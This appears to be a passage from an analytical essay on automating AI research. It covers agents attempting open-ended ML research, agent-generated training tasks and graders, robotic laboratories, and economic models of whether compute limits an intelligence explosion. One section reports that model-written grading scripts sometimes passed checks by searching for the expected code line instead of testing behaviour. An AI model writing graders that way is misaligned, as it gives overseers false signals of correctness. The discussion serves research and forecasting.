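Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so compute was not the binding constraint in these two runs. Kirgis and colleagues had based the budgets on the original authors' estimates of what answering the question would require, although the authors' own projects had taken longer and used far more chip time. The agents didn't know what to test next, so a larger budget would have helped them little.

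Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent's one clear improvement was finding a dataset with real changes, where the first agent had mostly relied on artificial ones. But it used up the $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out ideas and leaving too little to test the best one properly. Its paper also made no new contribution.

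### How far to trust the failures

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They did try to help the agents succeed, for example by adding instructions to explore for longer after trial runs had ended too early. The requirement that each agent produce a paper, even if it had found no answer, may have made the results look worse.

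The results may also be out of date for the best models. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. In the speedrun test, Fable 5 closed more than twice as much of the gap as either Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic has some evidence that models are getting better at research judgement. Its staff picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher was about to make a mistake, and asked different models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and from the best model of April 2026 in 64%. This evidence depends on Claude being a fair judge. It also doesn't show that models have better judgement than researchers,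 because every example was a human mistake.

So far, agents have succeeded most clearly when experiments required few resources and a program scored the results. The score probably matters a great deal. Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents and the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues both had to choose their own methods over a long project, but only Anthropic's could always see whether they were making progress. Still, the projects differed in other ways. Researchers also tend to build demonstrations where scoring is easy, so most successes will be on such tasks even if agents can do more.

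A better test would be to give the same agent the same question with and without a score. The data question would suit this well, because a detector either catches a real change in the data or misses it. Researchers could give one copy of the agent a set of known changes to detect and leave another copy to design its own tests. If only the first succeeded, the main obstacle would be deciding what to measure.

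AI reviewers might eventually provide a score for open-ended research too. In this study, the agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft, although one of the outside tools recommended accepting early versions. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that the human experts rejected both papers, so it is unclear whether the stricter reviewers would recognise a good paper.

### What carries over to larger models

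Engineering savings are the easiest to carry over. In METR's test, for example, GPT-5.5 found a faster way to feed text to the chips. A change like this doesn't alter the model, so checking it takes little compute, and the company can use the freed chips for more experiments. The gain was only 0.4%, but many such savings could add up until the code runs nearly as fast as the hardware allows.

Agents can also save researchers' time. Kirgis and colleagues cite OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. They note that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the model doesn't mention this. Even if the claim is accurate, the work mainly saved labour and may not have reduced the compute needed.

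Better training settings are less certain to carry over, because the best settings often depend on model size. Karpathy's 11% gain held on a somewhat larger model, but frontier models are far larger. If the full gain did carry over, it would equal about three and a half weeks of growth in training compute at the recent rate of fivefold a year. A company would need many such gains every year to change the pace of progress much.

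New ideas could help far more, but the evidence that agents can find them is much weaker. The agents in the speedrun tests mostly recombined known methods, and Anthropic's weak-to-strong method worked less well on large models. The five-minute loop may also reject ideas whose benefits grow with scale, an effect that *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* discusses.

To address the problem of scale, Karpathy proposes having many agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones, which he calls "just engineering", according to Kahn. Human researchers already work this way. Agents would save researchers time in the early steps, but each large test would still need as much compute unless the agents also found a way to learn more from smaller tests.

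How much agents' lack of new ideas matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer are years apart, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, agents could speed up most of the work without deep ideas of their own. But Anthropic also says progress depends on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets results, so compute supply would matter more as agents took over the rest of the work.

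## Whether agents can produce the missing domain data

Agents could ease the shortage of domain data in two ways. They can build training tasks and graders in software, which suits work that people do on computers. They can also run physical experiments to collect new measurements. Agents can easily make thousands of software tasks, but many of them are faulty. A model can learn something new about the world from laboratory measurements, but these take much longer to get.

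### Turning past work into training tasks

*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Alibaba turned public pull requests from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into 807,693 training tasks. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and it often comes with a description of the bug, the programmer's fix and tests that show whether the fix works.

Suppose a programmer fixed a bug that made an online shop sometimes charge customers twice. An agent takes the shop's code from before the fix, installs the software it depends on, and writes a script to detect the bug. The agent revises the script until it fails on the old version and passes on the fixed one. The script can then grade another model's attempts to repair the old version. On a set of pull requests held back for testing, this repeated checking raised the share of successful builds from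 82.6% to 94%.

A script can pass this check without testing the program. It might only search the code for the line the programmer added, and would then reject a different repair that works equally well. Alibaba's system therefore has a language model read each script and reject any that only search the text. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two versions 85% of the time, but about 7 percentage points of that came from shortcuts like this.

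The filtering also narrowed the variety of tasks. The team started with 33.3 million pull requests and kept about 1 million, dropping very large changes and any without tests. Agents then built working tasks from about three quarters of these. In the trial, Alibaba's model succeeded with 85% of the Python projects but 58% of those in C and C++. The collection is therefore skewed towards smaller changes with tests, in languages that are easy to set up.

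Some tasks still had faults, including vague descriptions and tests that didn't match them. The team built another agent to judge the quality of each task, but it was right on only 79% of the examples that people had labelled.

People had already done the hardest part by noticing each bug, describing it and fixing it. The agents converted this expert work into a form that models can train on. Few other professions leave public records like these.

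### Inventing tasks from scratch

Where no such records exist, agents have to invent the tasks. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) describes a system that starts from a short request, such as one for ten email tasks of medium difficulty. One agent breaks the request into parts that a program can check, another writes the tasks, and a third tests them. The system produced 1,040 environments for $80 in model use, or about 8 cents each, compared with the usual $200 to $2,000 for a human-made task.

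Generated environments are cheap but can have many defects. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 websites that language models had generated for training, with 6,842 tasks between them. The average site had 12.4 defects, and only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. For example, a shop might lack the button for placing an order or show a product that was missing from its database. After automatic checks and repairs, 94.8% of the tasks could be completed.

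Mechanize assumed $480 of compute per task. At that rate, a company training on 1,000 unchecked tasks would waste about $247,000 on the 514 impossible ones. If the tasks were repaired first, it would waste about $25,000. *AutoGym* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the way existing systems typically write a task before establishing that it has a solution that a program can verify.

Other errors are harder to notice. According to *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026), small mistakes in a simulation's physics or rules can build up over thousands of steps and corrupt the training. The agents in that project rewrote existing simulators to run faster, so they could compare their versions with the originals, which isn't possible for an invented negotiation because it has no original.

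If one model writes both the questions and the answers, a new model trained on them can also learn its mistakes. *ReSyn* (2026) reduces this risk by having the model write a program that checks answers. For a puzzle about seating guests at a table, the program can test a proposed seating against every rule, even if the model that wrote it couldn't solve the puzzle. Training with such programs improved results on a set of hard reasoning problems by 14%, compared with 4% for training without them. The model still writes the rules, though, so any misunderstanding it has of the real job would carry over into the training data.

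Invented tasks can teach skills that carry over to similar work. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had models copy real websites and set their own tasks on the copies. Agents trained this way also improved on websites they had never seen, and adding more copied sites helped further. This is good evidence that software can replace some human-made web tasks, but it doesn't show that practice on websites improves a model's legal or medical judgement.

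Variety is harder to achieve without real examples to copy. A thousand email tasks from one model will mostly reflect that model's idea of office work. Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs, who has a commercial interest in human-made tasks, told Transformer that anyone who tries to scale up too quickly will "just produce slop".

### One automated laboratory, step by step

Some data is missing because nobody knows the answer yet. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid containing machinery extracted from cells. They ran the tests with a protein that glows green, because its brightness shows how much protein a mixture has made.

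The system repeated this cycle:

1. GPT-5 studies the earlier results and forms a hypothesis, for example that more of a cheap buffer would keep the acidity stable and so increase output.
2. It designs a plate of 384 tiny wells, with 78 recipes in four copies each. The other wells hold controls and known amounts of protein.
3. A program rejects any design that the robots couldn't carry out.
4. Robots put 20 microlitres of liquid into each well and keep the plate at 30°C, usually for 20 hours.
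5. An instrument measures the glow, and software converts it into grams of protein per litre and returns the results to GPT-5.

In six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes on 580 plates and produced almost 150,000 measurements. The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous published best of $698. It also made 27% more protein per litre.

It is unclear how much of this was due to GPT-5. In the first round, copies of the same recipe often gave very different results until Ginkgo's staff adjusted the ingredients. Before the fourth round, they also improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best recipe. Results then improved sharply, but too much had changed at once to tell why. Running an older search algorithm on the same robots would help separate the causes.

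The winning figures came from follow-up tests that people did by hand in small tubes. The best recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in the tubes, compared with 0.29 in the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid in a plate. The robots were therefore measuring an imperfect stand-in for the result that mattered. OpenAI also cautions in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that the result covers one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried another of their top recipes on 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six.

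### When the laboratory misreads its results

A physical experiment also needs a grader to interpret its measurements. Interpretation was the weak point of A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Its robots mixed and heated powders to make materials that researchers had predicted by computer. Software then used the way each product scattered X-rays to determine whether it was the intended material. In 2023, according to Chemistry World, the team reported that A-Lab had run 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

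Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials were new. They argued that the software had misidentified most of them. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The predictions had assumed a separate position for each element, and the two arrangements can look alike in X-ray data. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, conceded that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

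*Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team reanalysed the X-ray data by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, with the other four inconclusive. Outside experts reviewed this analysis. The correction largely settles the argument about novelty in the critics' favour, but the two sides still disagree about what many of the samples were. If a company trained a model on such results, any misidentified samples would add errors to the training data.

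### Newer laboratories

AI systems have since taken on more of the planning. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project with the chemistry company Molecule.one. GPT-5.4 generated thousands of research proposals, and chemists chose four of the best-ranked to test. To test one of them, an automated laboratory ran 10,080 reactions and raised the average yield of a reaction used to make medicines from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand, and 11 improved. The project took three months.

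Molecule.one completed a similar project with Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 31 days, ending in November 2026. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the first 384 experiments largely failed because nearly all contained two incompatible ingredients. Neither the AI nor the chemists had foreseen this. One experiment worked because it happened to leave out the problem ingredient, so the team replaced that ingredient and succeeded in 37 of the next 96 attempts.

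Laboratories can also automate longer chains of work. Nakamura's *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (2026) describes AutoDNA, a Chinese system that coordinates more than 20 kinds of instrument. It used 11,382 machine operations to write digital data into DNA and read it back without errors. People still refill the chemicals and maintain the machines.

### How much data a laboratory can supply

Ginkgo's laboratory produced about 820 measurements a day. The previous best recipe cost $1,676 per litre, and at that price the ingredients for one 20-microlitre reaction cost about 3 cents. Plates, robots and staff cost extra, so suppose each measurement costs $1 in total. All 150,000 measurements would then cost $150,000, which is very little for a frontier AI company.

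Suppose the company uses the laboratory as a grader for reinforcement learning. The model attempts 300 tasks 64 times each, and every attempt produces a recipe for making a particular protein. Testing each of the 19,200 recipes in four copies takes 76,800 measurements, which would cost $76,800 at $1 each and take about 94 days. By comparison, a program could check 19,200 spreadsheets in minutes. Smith and colleagues believe they produced enough data to support reinforcement learning, and by this arithmetic their six months of work would cover about two such training runs.

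The data would add almost nothing to the bulk text language models learn from. At 100 tokens per measurement, 150,000 measurements make 15 million tokens, or about a hundred-thousandth of Chinchilla's training text.

A specialised model can do a lot with much less data. Molecule.one's *How Did a Startup End Up Running World's Largest Microliter-Scale HTE Reaction* (2025) reports that the company has run more than 300,000 reactions and now runs 12,000 a week. In the company's own test on 100 reactions with unfamiliar ingredients, 87% of the reactions its model rated most promising worked, compared with 60% for three chemists with doctorates. At its current pace, the company could repeat all 300,000 reactions in 25 weeks.

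### Delays that automation can and can't remove

Automation removes much of the waiting between experiments. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the US, a scientist and an engineer could spend weeks working out instructions for a robot. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* describes an agent that translates the scientist's goals into those instructions. Robots can work overnight, but samples may still have to queue for them. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates stood for up to 30 hours instead of 20. More robots would shorten these queues.

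Speeding up planning hardly helps once it is already fast. RBC-Ukraine reports that Gemini and Molecule.one's system wrote the plan for the 384 experiments in 30 minutes, so instant planning would have saved half an hour in a month-long project. Some laboratories already generate more hypotheses than they test. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that an AI system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast involving 16 amino acids, and that the researchers tested hypotheses about only five of those amino acids.

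An experiment on cells, chemical reactions, patients or markets can't finish faster than the process it measures. More robots can run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten the wait when each experiment depends on the result of the last. The table below shows how long 100 experiments would take if run one after another. The waiting times for patients and customers are assumed.

| Result the researchers wait for | Time for each result | Time for 100 in a row |
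|---|---|---|
| Score of a small language model | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| Protein output of a cell-free mixture | 20 hours | 12 weeks |
| Patients' response to a treatment | 6 months | 50 years |
| Customers' decision to renew a yearly contract | 1 year | 100 years |

Real research is less rigid than this, because scientists test many ideas in parallel and can learn more from each round. Some chemistry is also very fast. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that PoLARIS, a laboratory that makes light-emitting materials in tiny flowing droplets, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours. Doctors can sometimes save time by measuring an early sign, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of waiting to see how long patients live. But the early sign may mislead them, just as Ginkgo's plate results poorly predicted how the best recipe would perform in a tube.

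### General progress and progress in one science

Generated software tasks matter most for general AI progress, because one model can use them to practise many kinds of computer work, including AI research. A company with reliable graders could replace some scarce human-made data by using compute to generate, test and attempt tasks. Compute would then be more likely to be the main limit on progress. In fields where nobody can write a reliable grader, a company would still depend on experts.

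An automated laboratory mainly speeds up research in its own field. Cheaper protein helps biologists, but it doesn't make a model better at law or at designing other models. In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 received the results as files, and analysing them improved its next designs but not the model itself. Training a model on the results might also teach it to plan experiments in other fields, but the project didn't test this.

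The more data each new field requires, the more laboratories could hold back general progress. According to Transformer, Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need huge numbers of examples of expert work in every field. Progress would then be very uneven, with software far ahead of medicine. If Tom Davidson is right that a better learning algorithm would need only a small sample from each field, some of this data could be collected quickly. Ginkgo's laboratory could supply 5,000 measurements in about six days. But finding out how 5,000 patients fared five years after a treatment would still take at least five years.

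## How far research labour can replace compute

Where agents can generate and grade their own tasks, chips become more likely than data to limit progress. How much agents can then speed up AI research depends on how well research labour can replace experiment compute, for example through better-chosen or smaller tests. Economists have a formula for this kind of partial replacement, and much of the dispute about compute is over the value of one number in it.

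### The formula

A *production function* gives the output of a process from its inputs. The usual one for this question is:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, which here means the pace of software progress. L is research labour and K is experiment compute, both measured relative to today, so they start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters at the start compared with compute, and r sets how easily one input can replace the other.

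The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r). If it is 2, a company that minimizes its costs will use about 2% more compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is 0, the company needs the two inputs in a fixed ratio, whatever their prices. When r is below zero, the elasticity is below 1, and the scarcer input puts a ceiling on output.

Suppose labour and compute have equal weight (a = 0.5), compute stays fixed, and agents supply ten times as much labour. With r = −1, the bracket is 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55, so output is 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times the old level. The table gives the results for other values.

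| r | Elasticity | Output with 10× labour | Output with 1,000× labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the results are all within a factor of two of one another, so someone who thinks compute is a severe limit and someone who thinks it hardly matters would make similar forecasts for the early stages of automation. Their forecasts for a company with a thousand times the labour would differ by a factor of 16.

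In 2024 interviews for Forethought, AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be with 900 times as much labour, and their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times. If those answers refer to software progress, they correspond to values of r from about −1 to −0.07, which is nearly the whole range in the table.

The results also depend on a, the weight on labour. In a 2025 study for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on compute. In this formula, a company that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to its weight, so a would be about one third. With r = −0.2, that lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6 times the old pace, and ten times the labour gives 1.9 times the output instead of 2.8.

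### From software progress to overall progress

Extra research labour speeds up only the software part of AI progress. If software normally supplies a share s of progress, and its pace rises by a multiplier m while training compute keeps growing as before, then:

overall pace = (1 − s) + s × m

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.46, with a range from 0.31 to 0.71, as software's share of growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. At 0.46, ten times the labour would make overall progress 1.4 times as fast if r is −1, 1.8 times if r is −0.2, and 2.0 times if r is close to 0. To double the overall pace at the same share, software progress would have to be about 3.2 times as fast.

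If training compute stopped growing, the first term would disappear, and software would have to improve 2.2 times as fast to keep overall progress at its old pace. The required speedup could be higher, since Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past software gain appeared only in larger training runs. In that case, a halt in compute growth would also reduce m.

### What company spending suggests

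The elasticity can in principle be estimated from how companies responded as chips became cheaper and researchers more expensive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and estimated the elasticity in two ways.

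The baseline model treats all experiment compute alike and gives an elasticity of 2.58. With equal weights and fixed compute, ten times the labour would then produce about 4.6 times the output, and output could keep rising without limit as labour increased. The other model replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its frontier model, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

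In a simplified example, the same spending can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of its previous level, wages stay the same, and frontier training runs grow 100-fold. A company responds by buying 100 times as much experiment compute per researcher. The elasticity measured in compute is then 2, because a tenfold price change led to a 100-fold change in the mix of inputs.

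Now suppose a useful test has to use a fixed fraction of a frontier run's compute. Each test then needs 100 times as much compute as before, at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs ten times as much. The company still runs the same number of tests per researcher, so the elasticity is 0 when measured in tests.

The statistics give some support to the frontier-experiment model. If the baseline model were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the estimate, but the estimate changes completely. Whitfill and Wu still consider the data for the baseline model better, because the frontier-experiment model depends heavily on their weakest assumption.

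The two estimates rest on almost no figures for experiment compute. A press report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training, and both estimates apply that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong. The frontier-experiment model is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in the data. That model's near-zero result may therefore partly reflect the assumption.

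Other inputs are also rough. The staff counts include people who do no research. DeepMind's accounts cover wages for most years and OpenAI's only for 2016 to 2018, so many of the other wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company was using. Companies changed their mix of staff and chips for reasons other than price, and four companies are too few for those effects to average out.

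The two models still differ in most of their checks. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. Leaving out 2024, when AI may already have been helping with research, gives 2.64 and −0.13. But when they calculate compute prices differently, the baseline estimate drops to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, although an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling would be more than 300 times the old pace, so it would matter only after an enormous increase in labour.

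Which model is right depends on whether the compute needed for useful tests has to keep pace with frontier training runs. Barnett's figures suggest that for published first tests it grows, but more slowly than the compute for frontier runs. The figures don't cover the later tests companies use to confirm an idea at scale.

More than a year later, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on compute in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and called it mixed. They noted that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that further research might improve such extrapolation, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

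### The case against a low ceiling

Economists have estimated how well labour and capital replace each other in many industries. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines what those estimates would mean for AI. The values of r he cites run from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, they put the ceiling at about 2 to 100 times today's pace. Epoch AI had based its argument on an estimate for American manufacturing equivalent to r = −0.4, which puts the ceiling at about six times today's pace.

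Davidson thinks these estimates are a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas agents could multiply research labour by thousands. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Manufacturers also can't economise in some of the ways AI researchers can. For example, a washing-machine factory can't learn to build full-sized machines by making thousands of tiny ones.

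The estimates also mostly cover short periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff has too few machines for them, but over many years it can reorganise around the workers it has. The economist Charles Jones proposed in 2003 that this is why labour and capital seem to replace each other more easily in the long run. Davidson adds that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise a research programme in days or weeks. They still couldn't shorten the training runs needed to check that the new arrangement worked.

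Industry studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not more capable ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers who were asked what would happen if every researcher at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was that progress would be six times faster.

If more capable workers only write code and produce ideas faster, they add to L, and the ceiling stays the same. If they also design experiments that yield twice as much information per chip, the effect is the same as doubling K, so a ceiling of two becomes four. With ten times the information per chip, it becomes 20. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much experiments can improve, and Forethought's interviewees differed widely on this.

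Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, a company can train twice as many of them for its tests. Davidson thinks this undermines the assumption that K is fixed. These gains wouldn't allow more tests if tests had to stay near the frontier, because they would also make the frontier model more capable.

Davidson replies that the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is a good argument about the world as a whole but a weaker one about individual companies, which could have kept up their number of experiments by spending more. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, most research and development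 compute spending still went on things other than final training runs.

Davidson also considers any ceiling below ten implausible. If the ceiling were six, for example, trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make software improve seven times as fast. He reached this view after discussing with AI researchers what so much labour could do, from redesigning experiments to optimising every part of the code. But the formula is supposed to estimate how much that labour could achieve, so a sceptic who expects less from better experiments has no reason to accept his judgement.

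Davidson's best guess is that r lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between about 0.83 and 1. Other modellers assume less favourable values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses elasticities from 0 to 0.83, but these describe how well research tasks replace one another, and its model leaves out experiment compute.

Forethought suggests that the difference between −0.2 and 0 matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table above shows a threefold difference after a 1,000-fold increase in labour, so compute could begin to limit progress before then. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year, and he presents the whole analysis as a rough research note.

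### Does the formula fit the past?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to the formula itself. He imagines a company with today's chips and a single researcher who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary employee. With a low r, the formula implies that adding billions of superintelligences would make this company only a few times faster. But real companies with a few thousand ordinary employees are already far more than a few times faster than that lone researcher.

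The same problem arises with compute, because the formula treats labour and compute alike. A company whose only computer was a man with an abacus could conclude that modern chips would make its research only a few times faster. Davidson answers that the calculation is valid only when neither input is already a severe bottleneck. Bob's case fails this condition because he couldn't make good use of the chips he has. Both inputs still seem valuable to today's companies, which pay very high salaries for top researchers, who in turn ask for more chips.

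Greenblatt's stronger objection is historical. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the current boom in neural networks, while research labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If r were well below zero, compute would now be so plentiful relative to labour that companies would have little reason to buy more.

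Suppose compute and labour took equal shares of spending in 2012, and the ratio of compute to labour then rose 100,000-fold. With r = −0.4, compute's share would have fallen to about 1%. If its share is now about two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guess, r would have to be about 0.06, and there would be no ceiling. Davidson accepts that this is strong evidence against a low r when K means raw compute.

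The objection is much weaker if K means the number of near-frontier experiments, which grew far less. Davidson guesses that labour, adjusted for duplicated work and differences in quality, grew about tenfold. If the number of such experiments stayed the same, r = −0.4 would raise the share spent on experiments from a half to 72%, which also fits the guess of two thirds. Under these assumptions, even unlimited labour could make software progress only about 2.3 times as fast as today. The history of spending is thus compatible with a very low ceiling or none, depending, as in the study by Whitfill and Wu, on what counts as an experiment.

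### The slow corporation

Nobody can observe a company with 200,000 brilliant AI researchers, so Greenblatt approaches the question from the other direction. He asks how much a company would achieve with less labour than today's, and uses the answer to judge what more labour would do. His thought experiment has three companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
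| Quality | Median of a frontier company | Like today's staff | Like the world's 100 best |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which its AI workers think 50 times as fast as people. All three companies have the same total compute, so they differ only in labour. Most people expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt thinks people who expect this should also expect AutomatedCorp to achieve far more than NormalCorp, because it would be an odd coincidence if extra labour stopped helping at exactly the level of today's human researchers. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today,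 or if they worked a tenth as fast.

In the formula, a large slowdown from less labour doesn't imply an equally large speed-up from more. With r close to 0, a tenth of the labour makes research 3.2 times slower, and ten times the labour makes it 3.2 times faster. With r = −1, a tenth of the labour makes it 5.5 times slower, but ten times the labour makes it only 1.8 times faster. SlowCorp could therefore do very badly even if compute severely limits the gains from extra labour.

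It also needn't be a coincidence that today's companies are near the turning point, since they choose how many people to hire and how many chips to buy. A company with too few chips for its staff would buy more. Greenblatt answers that companies can't choose how fast or clever people are. No company can hire someone who thinks 50 times as fast, whatever the salary, so the limits of human ability have no particular connection with the point at which more thinking stops being useful. This is probably his best argument, but it suggests only that there is room for improvement and doesn't show how much.

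Part of SlowCorp's disadvantage comes from suddenly having 625,000 chips per researcher while using methods designed for a company with far fewer. If AI research had always been short of people, companies would have invested more in automatic searches for good settings and in training runs spread over many more chips. SlowCorp would still be slower than a normal company, but perhaps by much less. It also can't complete an ordinary months-long training run in a week. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore this by imagining that its chips are 50 times faster, but that is hard to do when forming an intuition about the result.

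Another objection is that some discoveries need large models, however clever the researchers are. AutomatedCorp might run millions of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 and never discover how to train a reasoning model, because a model that small can't reason well enough for the method to make a difference. If so, AutomatedCorp would use its extra labour to find many improvements to small models but would miss some of the most valuable discoveries.

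Greenblatt suggests that AutomatedCorp could forgo the largest training runs and aim for a final run of about 10^25 operations, a thousandth of what he expects frontier companies to use by then. That would leave it enough compute for many tests close to full size. He estimates that the smaller run would set the company back by a little over four years of ordinary algorithmic progress, which it could soon make up if it were moving many times faster.

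That run would still be about 17 times larger than Chinchilla's, so the company wouldn't be confined to models as limited as GPT-2. It would miss only the methods that need even larger models. Nobody knows how valuable those methods will be, and Gundlach and colleagues measured their scale-dependent gains on much smaller models than AutomatedCorp would use.

### Weak links

Some economists who study automation doubt that intelligence alone can speed up research very much, because they think research consists of many tasks and the one done worst limits the result. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models this with a formula related to the one above, in which a single number determines how far poor performance on one task holds back the rest. Jones's main example sets this number at −1, which matches the typical value from an earlier study he co-wrote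 of hundreds of scientific and technical fields.

Jones calculates that if machines now account for a third of research spending, making them infinitely good at the tasks they already do would make research only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of those tasks, with the rest left to equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, research would be 44% faster. AI would speed up research much more by taking over tasks from people. An infinitely productive AI that took over a quarter of today's human tasks could make research up to four times as fast, and one that took over 90% up to 225 times as fast.

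In these calculations, the research budget is fixed, but the laboratory can move money between tasks. The same reasoning can apply to AI companies. Suppose wages take one third of a company's research budget and chips for experiments take the rest. If agents did all the human work at no cost, research would speed up 2.25 times at a substitution parameter of −1. The extra labour alone would speed it up 1.5 times, and spending the saved wages on 50% more chips would give another factor of 1.5.

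History provides some support for the idea that weak links strongly limit progress. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, the economist whose 2003 work Davidson relies on, notes that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced nearly as much. He adds that people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Kirgis and colleagues also found that judgement, rather than compute, was the weak link for the agents they studied.

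The value of −1 is less certain for AI research than for the fields in the earlier study, which compared people rather than machines. Benjamin Jones also makes an exception for fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics and software design, where he thinks a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously. AI research resembles software design in its daily work, but its spending on experiments is more like that of a laboratory science.

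Davidson compares AI research to a set of alternative routes instead of a single chain. A company could improve its models with better small experiments, better tools around a finished model, or model-generated training data, and it needs only one of these routes to work well. The two pictures are compatible, since each route has its own weak links. A company would choose the route that its agents can automate most fully, so weak links would severely hold back progress only if every good route required large amounts of compute.

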